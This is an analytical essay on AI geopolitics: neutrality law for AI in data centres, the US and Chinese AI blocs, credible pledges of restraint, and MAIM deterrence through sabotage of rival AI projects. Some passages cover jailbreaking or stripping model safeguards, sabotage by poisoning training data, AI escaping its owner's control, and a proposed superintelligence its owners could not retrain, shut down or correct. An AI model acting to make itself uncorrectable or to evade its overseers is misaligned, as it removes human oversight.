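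Germany never invaded Switzerland during the Second World War. Historians disagree about how much this was due to the Swiss army, to the Alpine rail tunnels and the gold trade with Germany, or to Hitler's preoccupation with Britain and then the Soviet Union. Switzerland was also an exception, since Germany invaded five other neutral countries in the spring of 1940: Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Belgium, which it had also invaded in 1914.

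Neutrality did not protect the Swiss from coercion. Their army could make an invasion difficult, but it could not keep a supplier from cutting off coal, and Switzerland had almost none of its own. Germany stopped delivering coal in June 1940. In August the Swiss agreed to lend Germany 150 million francs to buy Swiss goods, and the credit later grew to more than a billion. In November they began blacking out their towns at night, as Germany had demanded, so that British bombers could not navigate by the lights. By early 1945 the Allies were winning, and under their pressure Switzerland froze German assets and cut back the coal traffic to Italy.

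### What a neutral owes to states at war

The law of neutrality applies only when other states are at war. Its main text for land warfare is the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*. Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable, and under Article 10 a neutral that defends its neutrality by force does not commit a hostile act. In return, the neutral must not let the states at war move troops, munitions or supplies across its territory or raise troops there. It must also keep them from building a wireless station "or other apparatus" there to communicate with their forces.

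The convention's rules on business are more lenient. Under Article 7, a neutral need not prevent exports of arms to either side. Under Article 8, it need not stop a belligerent from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them. If the neutral restricts any of these activities, Article 9 requires it to treat both sides alike and to ensure that private owners of the cables and equipment do the same.

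Article 20 limits the convention to wars in which every belligerent is a party to it. Britain signed but never ratified it, so as a treaty it would not govern a war that Britain was fighting. Most lawyers, however, treat the main rules as customary law, which also binds states that never ratified the convention.

### A belligerent's AI in a neutral data centre

The army of a country at war might rent computing power in a neutral country and run an AI system on it. One reading of the convention treats the data centre like a telegraph office. Its owner serves any paying customer, including the army, and Article 8 does not require the neutral country to intervene.

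The opposing view is that a telegraph line only carries an order, whereas an AI system may help decide what the order says, by choosing targets from satellite images or finding a way into an enemy's network. A data centre that does this resembles the military installations that Article 3 forbids. But Article 3 covers only equipment for communicating with an army's forces, and it exempts pre-war installations that also handle public messages. A public cloud service is therefore easier to justify than a cluster of chips reserved for an army.

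The usual guide to such questions is the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Most of the group thought Article 8 extends to the internet, while a minority would limit it to the equipment named in the article. The group also concluded that a neutral must not knowingly let a belligerent exercise "belligerent rights", which broadly means conducting hostilities, from computers on its territory. The manual predates today's AI systems, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

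| What the army does in the neutral country | Closest rule | Must the neutral stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips or a model from a private company | Article 7 | No |
| Sends messages over the public internet | Article 8, on the majority view | No |
| Runs a supply-planning model on a public cloud | Article 8, by analogy | Probably not |
| Picks targets with a model on a public cloud | Articles 3 and 8 point different ways | Unsettled |
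| Commands its forces from a cluster reserved for it | Articles 3 and 5 | Probably |
| Launches cyberattacks from the servers | Tallinn Manual | Yes, once it knows |

The neutral state may also be unable to tell which row of the table applies. If a customer's work is encrypted, the host cannot distinguish hospital scheduling from the planning of air strikes. If its duty begins only when it knows the work is military, it has a reason not to look, and the other belligerent has a reason to assume that the work is military.

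According to the manual, if a neutral state fails to end a serious violation by one belligerent, the other may take the steps necessary to stop it, including cyber operations, when the threat is immediate and there is no workable alternative. A country that rents out data centres to stay useful to both sides can therefore give one of them a reason to attack it and a legal argument for doing so.

A neutral state could ban all military work in its data centres. The ban would be formally impartial, as Article 9 requires. But if American companies owned every large site, the ban would hurt only the United States, and the neutral state would offend the government that licenses its chips.

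### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

While the United States and China are not at war, most governments face a milder choice between the groupings that each has built around AI. Pax Silica, the American grouping, aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and models. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The signatories include Japan, South Korea, India and the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June. The EU's members include neutral countries such as Austria, Ireland and Malta.

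Pax Silica members promise very little. In the founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they "encourage efforts", "seek" and "intend", and undertake only to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology to trusted partners. The text does not guarantee access or commit anyone to help a member under attack. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent.

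The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, the supply-chain agreement that India, Japan and South Korea signed with the United States and six others, sounds more like an alliance, but it creates working groups and imposes no duties. As printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), it calls the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and supports coordinated efforts against economic coercion. Nothing in it would oblige the other members to act if a cyberattack shut down one member's ports. It also gives members no remedy if the United States is the one applying the pressure.

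The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025, has a more formal structure. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and many Asian ones, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. Its stated aims include wider access to AI, but the ministry's account mentions no promise of defence.

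Neither grouping requires its members to fight, so even a permanently neutral state could join one or both without breaking the law of neutrality, though it would face a political obstacle to joining both.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people between Russia and China, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who signed it, also signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. By late October, Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groupings, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

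It has things both superpowers want, notably critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. It also earns about half its export income from oil and hopes AI will give it something else to sell. Business Standard reports that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, while a planned "data centre valley" built around Nvidia chips could bring in up to $10 billion.

American technology is much harder for Kazakhstan to replace than the investment. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. RUSI adds that the country's two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights published by Meta. Kazakhstan already has those weights, so Washington cannot withdraw them, but most of the 100,000 chips planned for the data centre valley have yet to arrive.

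Washington has objected to the double membership. The State Department says that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in efforts that "advance a competing vision for super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. In August, Reuters obtained a harsher draft letter addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunities. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it.

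The draft rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States, but it does not name China. Brookings points out that this wording could also cover a joint effort by middle powers that is unrelated to China. States that cooperate outside both blocs might therefore annoy Washington as much as states that join the Chinese one.

Whether hedging pays depends on what the second membership adds and what it puts at risk. Suppose American chips and models are worth 60 a year to Kazakhstan, and membership of the Chinese organisation adds 10. If p is the chance that Washington withholds the chips in response, joining both is worth

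10 + 60(1 − p)

compared with 60 for staying with the Americans alone. Joining both is better only if p is below 10/60, or about 17%. Once the data centre valley is running and American supply is worth 200, p has to be below 5%. The figures are invented, but on these assumptions every American chip that Kazakhstan installs makes a smaller threat enough to force a choice.

There are no reports so far that Washington has withheld anything from Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence is poor evidence of punishment. Other countries are hedging more cautiously. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and is considering joining the Chinese organisation, while Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to join Pax Silica too. Saudi Arabia has a deal to buy Nvidia chips, and the Saudi company Humain has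 launched a platform that runs on an open Chinese model. Buying from both sides without signing anything may attract less attention than signing with both, as Kazakhstan did.

### Which kinds of pressure neutrality can stop

Neutrality works best against military pressure, and only while at least two powers are competing. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, a neutral state could no longer be useful to both sides, and its army would be no obstacle. As long as no state has such an advantage, the Swiss case suggests that a neutral with strong defences and little that an invader needs has a fair chance of avoiding attack. AI could make a neutral's position more like Belgium's if the country hosts a large share of the world's computing power, because an attacker might want its data centres as Germany wanted the route through Belgium to France.

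Neutrality helps protect a state from cyberattack if the attacker wants it to stay out of a conflict, which it has already agreed to do, but not if the attacker wants minerals or a tariff cut. In peacetime, international law also gives a neutral state no more protection from hacking than it gives an ally. Malicious software can also spread beyond its target. The 2017 NotPetya attack, aimed at Ukraine, crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and other firms with no part in that conflict. Influence operations may be a greater danger to neutrals than to committed allies, because both sides could gain by swaying an undecided public, though there is little evidence either way.

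Neutrality helps least against a supplier that withdraws its models or chips. The neutral's defences don't help because the supplier never crosses its border, and the Hague Convention gives a neutral no right to buy from anyone. An ally can at least argue that the supplier needs its bases or its support against a rival, an argument the neutral has given up. The neutral can still threaten to buy from the other side, but that supply may be no more certain. According to Outlook Business, China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its own advanced models.

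A neutral state needs more AI capacity of its own than an ally does, much as Switzerland needed a larger army than a country of its size with strong allies. Switzerland has begun to build that capacity with Apertus, an open model that its public universities released in 2025. Anyone in the country can run it without a foreign company's permission, although the universities trained it on chips from Nvidia, a US company.

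### Neutral ground for assets and inspectors

Neutral states have long given rivals a place to meet or to store assets. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been based in neutral Austria since 1957, and an agency that verified limits on AI could also be based in a neutral state. A neutral state could also hold chips in escrow for a leading state that wanted to show restraint.

Neutral inspectors have a mixed record. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks, two countries chosen by each side, to check that neither side brought in new weapons. Being neutral did not get the inspectors into the places that mattered. The American-led command complained that the North was bringing in arms away from the agreed ports, and in 1956 it ended the inspections in the South.

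A custodian must also be able to refuse a demand to hand over what it holds. Before the German invasion of 1940, Belgium's central bank entrusted about 200 tonnes of gold to the Bank of France, and after France's defeat the Vichy government gave it to Germany. France was not neutral, but a small neutral state holding a superpower's chips might come under the same pressure. Refusing would be even harder if its own hospitals and banks ran on that superpower's models.

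Both rivals must also keep believing that the host is neutral. In 2022, after Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. A host for AI assets would face the same problem if it had to join one side's export controls to get chips for its data centres.

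## Pledges of restraint by the leading state

A state with a large lead in AI may benefit from limiting what it can do to others. A rival that expects to lose its sovereignty once the lead becomes overwhelming may attack while it still can, and the leader would suffer badly in such a war even if it won. The leader could reduce this danger by promising not to use its power to take away the rival's sovereignty, but only if the rival believed the promise. The rival might doubt it, since Russia broke a similar promise to Ukraine.

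### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*. It agreed to give them up, and in Budapest on 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994). The three powers pledged to respect Ukraine's borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and to refrain from economic coercion that would subordinate its sovereign rights to their own interests. That wording is broad enough to cover cutting off access to AI models to win a political concession.

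The signatories agreed to do very little if one of them broke its pledges. If Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In any other case, the four governments would only consult one another.

The United States refused to sign anything legally binding about Ukraine's security. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia therefore "reaffirmed" commitments from earlier documents such as the UN Charter, as American negotiators recall in the Belfer Center's *Ukraine Illuminated Insiders Parse 1994 Budapest Memorandum Then and Now*. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, explains that Washington and London offered "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a commitment to fight. American officials told the Ukrainians that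 the United States would act if Russia broke its promises, but would not send troops.

In August 2013 Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. It seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By the end of 2024 the United States had given Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid. This aid greatly increased Russia's losses in the war, but the Budapest Memorandum had given Russia little reason to expect such aid.

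Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, has argued that neither side foresaw such a breach, and that Ukraine would otherwise have sought firmer guarantees. An article in Lawfare disputes this. Either way, Russia had offered no collateral that it would lose by invading. Ukraine gave up its warheads permanently, though CISAC doubts Ukraine could have afforded to maintain them. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, has since said that the country trusts "the strength of our army and weapons" instead of pledges.

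### What the United States would promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a promise that its adversaries would find easier to believe. Their strategy, which they call restraint, is to choose not to threaten the survival of other states even if powerful AI made it easy. This is narrower than Russia's 1994 promise because it leaves out economic coercion. Washington could keep the promise and still cut off an ally's access to AI models to win a tariff concession. The main purpose is to stop a frightened rival from attacking first. In the inequality from the first section, restraint lowers *a*, the penalty the rival expects even if it holds back.

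Patell and Guest argue that a pledge of restraint would serve the United States' own interest, though some Americans might see it as an undue concession to adversaries. The country would give up only the ability to dominate others, they argue, and would be less likely to face a ruinous war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

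### Changes in power and intentions

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a believable promise, and Ukraine faced both. The first is the power shift problem, in which a state may find that a promise no longer suits it once it has become much stronger. Russia was poor and weak in 1994 and much stronger by 2014. The second is the type shift problem, named after the game theorist's word for a player's hidden characteristics. A state's intentions may change because power changes the aims of those in office or because new people replace them, as in Russia, where Vladimir Putin broke the memorandum that Boris Yeltsin had signed.

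Even a small chance of such a change can be too much for a rival. Suppose again that the rival would lose 1,000 if the leader abused a decisive advantage and 40 by attacking first. Suppose also that the rival is sure the leader will gain that advantage and sure the leader's present government would not abuse it. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival still waits only if it puts the chance of a change for the worse at 40/1,000, or 4%, or less. Few rivals would put the chance that low for a country that elects a president every four years.

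*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why a rising power finds it harder to make promises believable than threats. A state that is willing to fight while it is weak will be even more willing once it is strong, so its threats become more credible. But a hostile state has good reason to behave well until it is strong, so good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do later. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, but American observers knew that a hostile China might have done the same to avoid containment. Failed reassurance does not always lead to preventive attack, and in this case the United States hedged against China's rise instead.

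### Four ways to attach a cost to a promise

A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. Tying hands creates a cost that leaders suffer only if they break their word, while sinking costs means incurring a cost up front. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by considering when a state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

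| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Possible use for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that voters and allies would enforce |
| Sunk | At once | None | Money spent now on making AI respect sovereignty |
| Installment | Over time | None | Funding the same research for years |
| Reducible | At once | It recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Chips held abroad as a deposit |

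Patell and Guest examine each kind with a simple game. A leader about to gain a decisive advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader accepts a loss, m, as a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to dominate. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and domination would be worth G = 300 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

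Paying a sunk cost, m, does not work as a signal of restraint in this game. To deter an aggressive leader from paying it, m must exceed 400, because a leader that pays less and then dominates still does better than it would in a war, where it would lose 100. A restrained leader does not expect to gain from dominating, so it would pay at most 100 to avoid that war. But an aggressive leader could also pay 100, wait, and then dominate, coming out 200 ahead.

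Installment costs fail for the same reason. In Quek's example of an American base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. If the leader must pay for years whatever it does, the payments do not make domination less attractive. And if a dominant leader could stop paying, an aggressive leader would pay even less to pose as a restrained one.

Tying hands can work because the penalty, m, falls only on a leader that breaks its promise. An aggressive leader would gain 300 − m by dominating, so it holds back if m is at least 300. Aggressive and non-aggressive leaders then both make the promise and keep it, so the rival does not learn which kind it faces but no longer needs to know. The promise could reveal an aggressive leader only if that leader preferred immediate war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that the rival would catch up.

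It is hard to find a penalty of 300 that a dominant state would still feel. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. The evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the fear of such punishment can make assurances credible, while Yoder cites experiments in which the punishment was weaker for broken assurances than for broken threats, or absent. Allies could punish a broken promise by leaving, but Yoder points out that this works only if they have somewhere else to go. An ally that depends on the leader for both defence and AI may have no alternative.

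Reducible costs also depend on later conduct, but not on anyone's disapproval. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. It pays for them now and recovers part of the cost if war comes, because fewer of its people die. In Patell and Guest's version, the state instead recovers its payment by keeping the peace. This works in their game if the payment is at least as large as the gain from domination.

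Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. A high cost of any kind made the threat more credible, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible. This is somewhat encouraging for deposits, but the respondents were judging threats rather than promises, and the country making the threat was not about to become all-powerful.

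### Rules for models and for presidents

In the simplest proposal, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI models should behave, and train the models accordingly. This would give some evidence of American intentions even if developers could easily reverse it. If it worked perfectly, it would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes domination difficult or impossible afterwards.

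Nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards work perfectly. Users regularly trick models into doing what their developers forbid, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A government could also switch off the safeguards before an attack, just as the UK AI Security Institute switched them off for its tests. A rival would therefore need evidence about the version the military uses and about whether a secret model exists. Gathering that evidence would require intrusive inspection.

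A model that refuses to attack anyone can still help build things that its owner uses to attack. It might improve engines, sensors and materials for civilian customers, and a defence contractor could then put them into missiles without the model's help. It might also help design a successor that would not refuse to attack. Developers could train each model to work only on successors with the same principles, but they would have to preserve this restriction through many generations of models. They would also give up some of their ability to correct a model that turned out to be dangerous.

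Other measures would restrict the country's leaders. As of early 2026, a president who sent American forces into hostilities without authorisation had to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally withdraw them after 60 days. Lawyers for earlier administrations had found ways around this, arguing that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that those on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state.

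The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. A president could also order the attack as a covert action, and in "extraordinary circumstances" would have to tell only eight congressional leaders beforehand. Congress could close these gaps. It could also forbid the Pentagon to withhold details of secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the committees that oversee them.

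Such laws would help against a single reckless president, but much less if Congress agreed with the president or if the president was strong enough to ignore Congress. Passing a new law on AI-built superweapons also carries a risk, because a rival may take it as a sign that the United States is close to having some.

### Chips held in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The United States could place a stake with another country and lose it by trampling a rival. A leader that keeps its promise keeps the stake. One that breaks it gains G but loses the stake, worth S, with probability p. Breaking the promise is therefore worth G − pS, and the pledge holds if

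pS ≥ G

Patell and Guest assume in their model that the loss is certain (p = 1). In practice, the host might not notice the breach in time or might not dare to act.

| Situation | Stake (S) | Chance of losing it (p) | Expected loss (pS) | Gain from domination (G) | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 300 | Holds |
| Larger gain | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 900 | Fails |
| Larger gain and larger stake | 1,125 | 0.8 | 900 | 900 | Just holds |
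| Modest gain, leader may retake the stake | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 300 | Fails |

If the leader would gain 900 by breaking its pledge, a stake of 500 is too small to deter it, even if the leader is certain to lose the stake. The stake also has to keep its value to the leader as AI makes the leader richer. A deposit of $500 billion would be enormous today, but might matter little to a country whose economy had grown tenfold.

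A fixed return date is another problem, because a leader that gets its stake back after ten years can behave well for ten years and attack in the eleventh. Patell and Guest suggest a stake that the leader can leave abroad indefinitely, such as AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and run its models on them remotely. It would lose little by leaving them there while it complied, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

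Using chips as the stake would also partly solve the problem of size. If the agreement set the stake as a share of the leader's total computing power, the stake would grow as that power grew. But chips age, so the leader would have to keep sending new ones, and a government planning to break its promise might quietly stop sending them.

The leading state might also take its stake back by force. The host can make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it sees an attack on anyone, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same moment. But as the leader's AI advantage grows, domination becomes more attractive (G rises) and such a raid becomes easier (p falls), and both changes weaken the pledge. If the host depended on the leader's models, p would be lower still.

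Escrow might work better against ordinary coercion than against domination, because the leader would have much less to gain. Patell and Guest do not propose it for that purpose. Suppose the leader wants a tariff concession worth 20. A threat to destroy its entire stake of 500 would be out of proportion, and the leader would doubt that the host would carry it out. The agreement could instead set a forfeit of 25 for such a breach. With p at 0.8, the leader would expect to lose 20, just enough to cancel its gain. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as coercion and who decides.

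The leader would have reasons to refuse. A host could coerce the leader by threatening to seize the chips over an unrelated dispute. Patell and Guest also worry that adversaries would demand further promises once they knew the United States could bind itself. They think Washington would be very unlikely to accept any such arrangement today.

### Weapons that only defend, and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also take the idea of an "active shield" from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. This is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, because it checks for signs of one before it arms itself. A leading state armed mostly with such weapons could defend itself but could not easily strike first. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although they stop an unauthorised person from using a weapon, not the government itself.

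A rival would be reassured only if it believed that the leader could not remove the restriction or build ordinary weapons in secret, or unlock the shield by faking an attack. The leader, in turn, would fear that an enemy could hide a real attack and keep the shield locked. A simpler restriction would be harder to fool. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, since a machine can establish where it is more easily than who started a war.

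A purely defensive weapon can still help a coercer. A state with a good enough missile defence can attack with other weapons without fearing retaliation. Yoder adds that other states learn little about a state's intentions from its choice of defensive weapons when those are also the most efficient, because many hostile states would buy them too. When they are less efficient, even a peaceful state makes itself less secure by limiting itself to them.

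Automatic loss of assets would work more like escrow, but a machine would take the place of the host. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. Even an automatic penalty therefore depended partly on other states to carry it out.

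A shutdown switch inside the leader's data centres would not depend on other states, but the leader could tamper with it or build new data centres without one. The leader would also fear that an enemy could trigger the switch with forged evidence and then attack while the data centres were down. The more the leader stood to lose from a shutdown, the more certain it would have to be that nobody could trigger one this way.

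### A superintelligence that refuses

Forethought proposes building the pledge into the AI itself. In the second stage of its plan, middle powers would use their leverage, while they still have it, to insist that American superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else.

According to the plan, the United States has reason to agree. It would give up little, because seizing other countries is not an important American goal. In return, other states would cooperate economically, leave its data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

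The author also raises the severe objection that the promise would be truly binding only if the United States could not break it however hard it tried. It would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a more powerful one, or send the army to destroy its data centres. Americans would have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently, which the author thinks might seem insane to them. If the AI's principles were badly chosen, nobody could correct them.

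Other countries would also find the promise very hard to check. They would need to know whether people and other AI systems together could still overpower the AI, which the author compares to predicting who would win a civil war. They could not rely on examining how developers had trained the AI.

The author expects governments to hand control gradually to AI that refuses to crush other states, with no clear point at which the handover becomes irreversible. Middle powers could start now by asking to see the specifications of models the US government uses and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. The longer they wait, the less they will have to bargain with. A partial handover would leave the United States some ability to correct the AI, so other states could not be fully certain that the promise would hold.

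### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest concede that making a believable promise of restraint would be very difficult if adversaries were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample them. But they expect rivals to be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States will gain it or would abuse it. Partial reassurance may then be enough to avert a preventive attack.

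With the earlier figures, a rival that was sure the leader would gain a decisive advantage waited only if it put the chance of abuse at 4% or less. Suppose the rival now sees a 20% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the leader will get it. The chance that the leader gains the advantage is then 10%, and the rival waits as long as it puts the chance of abuse at 40% or less. A leader could plausibly bring the rival's estimate down to that level with measures that fall far short of a guarantee, such as a role for Congress, public rules for military AI and regular talks. Assurances are easy to give, but regular talks at least provide the rival with fresh evidence when a new government takes office.

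The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up. The rival could wait through a few years of American superiority if it trusted the United States for that long. Even a temporary escrow can therefore help, since it would give the two sides time to negotiate or the rival time to improve its own AI.

Measures of restraint can also make a rival more afraid if they convince it that the technology is real. If a new law on AI weapons raised the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 20% to 40%, the rival would wait rather than attack only if it put the chance that the United States would abuse that advantage at 20% or less. The law would have to halve the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse just to leave it no more inclined to attack than before. The United States could reduce this risk by adopting such rules early and applying them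 to all new weapons, so that the rules revealed nothing about its progress in AI.

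## Threats to disable rival AI projects, and verified limits between rivals

A rival that doubts the leader's promises can threaten to disable the AI project that would give the leader its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in March 2025 that the great powers could already do this to one another, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states hold back from bidding for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could also agree to limit their projects and check each other's data centres, perhaps because each fears sabotage otherwise.

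### What MAIM threatens

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state threatens a smaller harm at an earlier stage, disabling a rival's AI project before it produces anything the rival could use to dominate others.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would start with espionage, to learn which data centres and teams matter. Next would come covert sabotage, in which a blackmailed employee might corrupt the training data, or hackers might degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. If sabotage failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby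 power plant, and then bomb the data centre itself, though the authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The most serious steps are threats against targets unrelated to AI, and wider war.

Several measures are meant to keep the standoff stable. Rivals would tell each other in advance which projects would provoke which response. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and separate everyday AI services from the projects that frighten others. They would also let each other monitor some of what happens inside the data centres, for example through AI inspectors that report a breach without revealing trade secrets.

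MAIM concerns only bids for dominance. It does not help a country that faces a cyberattack by today's models or loses access to them.

### Why losing the project may not be enough

Suppose a superintelligence project is worth 100 to the state pursuing it. Its rival has a 60% chance of detecting the project and, if it does, a 70% chance of disabling it. The rival therefore has a 42% chance of stopping the project, which leaves the state with an expected value of 58. If the state risks nothing but the project, it will go ahead, because giving up is worth nothing.

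Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, quote this objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues. A state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. To deter it, the rival must add a penalty X whenever it detects the project, such that

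58 − 0.6X ≤ 0

X must then be at least 97, nearly as much as the project is worth. The penalty could include sanctions or attacks on other targets.

| Case | Chance of detection | Chance of disabling it, if detected | Project survives | Further penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.7 | 58% | 97 |
| Better hidden | 0.3 | 0.7 | 79% | 263 |
| Better protected | 0.6 | 0.35 | 79% | 132 |
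| Open to inspection | 0.95 | 0.7 | 34% | 35 |
| Open to inspection and within the rival's reach | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 10 |

In this example, hiding the project and protecting it raise its chance of survival equally. But hiding it weakens deterrence far more, because a rival cannot punish a state for a project it has not found.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that pursues dominance anyway. The state must spend money and time on protection, which slows its research. If it keeps refusing inspections and talks while its rivals escalate, the rivals learn that it is hostile and can justify stronger action. They might also steer it towards less dangerous methods by threatening only the riskiest ones. These are real benefits, but delay and better information fall short of the deterrence implied by MAIM's name. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that MAIM deters, because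 they doubt that a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. In the example, that depends on whether the state expects a penalty of 97.

### Mistaking one kind of project for another

Rivals may also attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. Rehman and his colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warns that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM, arguing that frightened states would spy on and sabotage each other even if no one had named the practice.

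That answers only part of the objection. Preparing sabotage and treating it as legitimate could make a nervous government more willing to act on an inaccurate report. Such mistakes also weaken the deterrent. Suppose a state that holds back still has a 20% chance of suffering the penalty, X, because its rival misreads an ordinary project. Holding back is then worth −0.2X, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 97 to 145. Better intelligence can therefore strengthen the deterrent as much as a harsher penalty can.

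### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to draw a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than helping people do it. They fear that such a project could leap far ahead of its rivals or escape its owner's control, which would endanger even the owner's allies.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, it would take months to years. They add that if the line proved too late, states that could inspect one another's data centres could agree on an earlier one.

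Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a blackout caused by a cyberattack is visible to everyone, while the move from AI-assisted to fully automated research happens inside a company, perhaps over many months. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether a person or a model chose the experiments. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves agree that a threat to attack at "AGI", a loosely defined level of general ability, would be too vague to work.

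### Protecting data centres

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja judged AI projects easy to sabotage. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most companies' security is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix these weaknesses quickly would fall behind its competitors.

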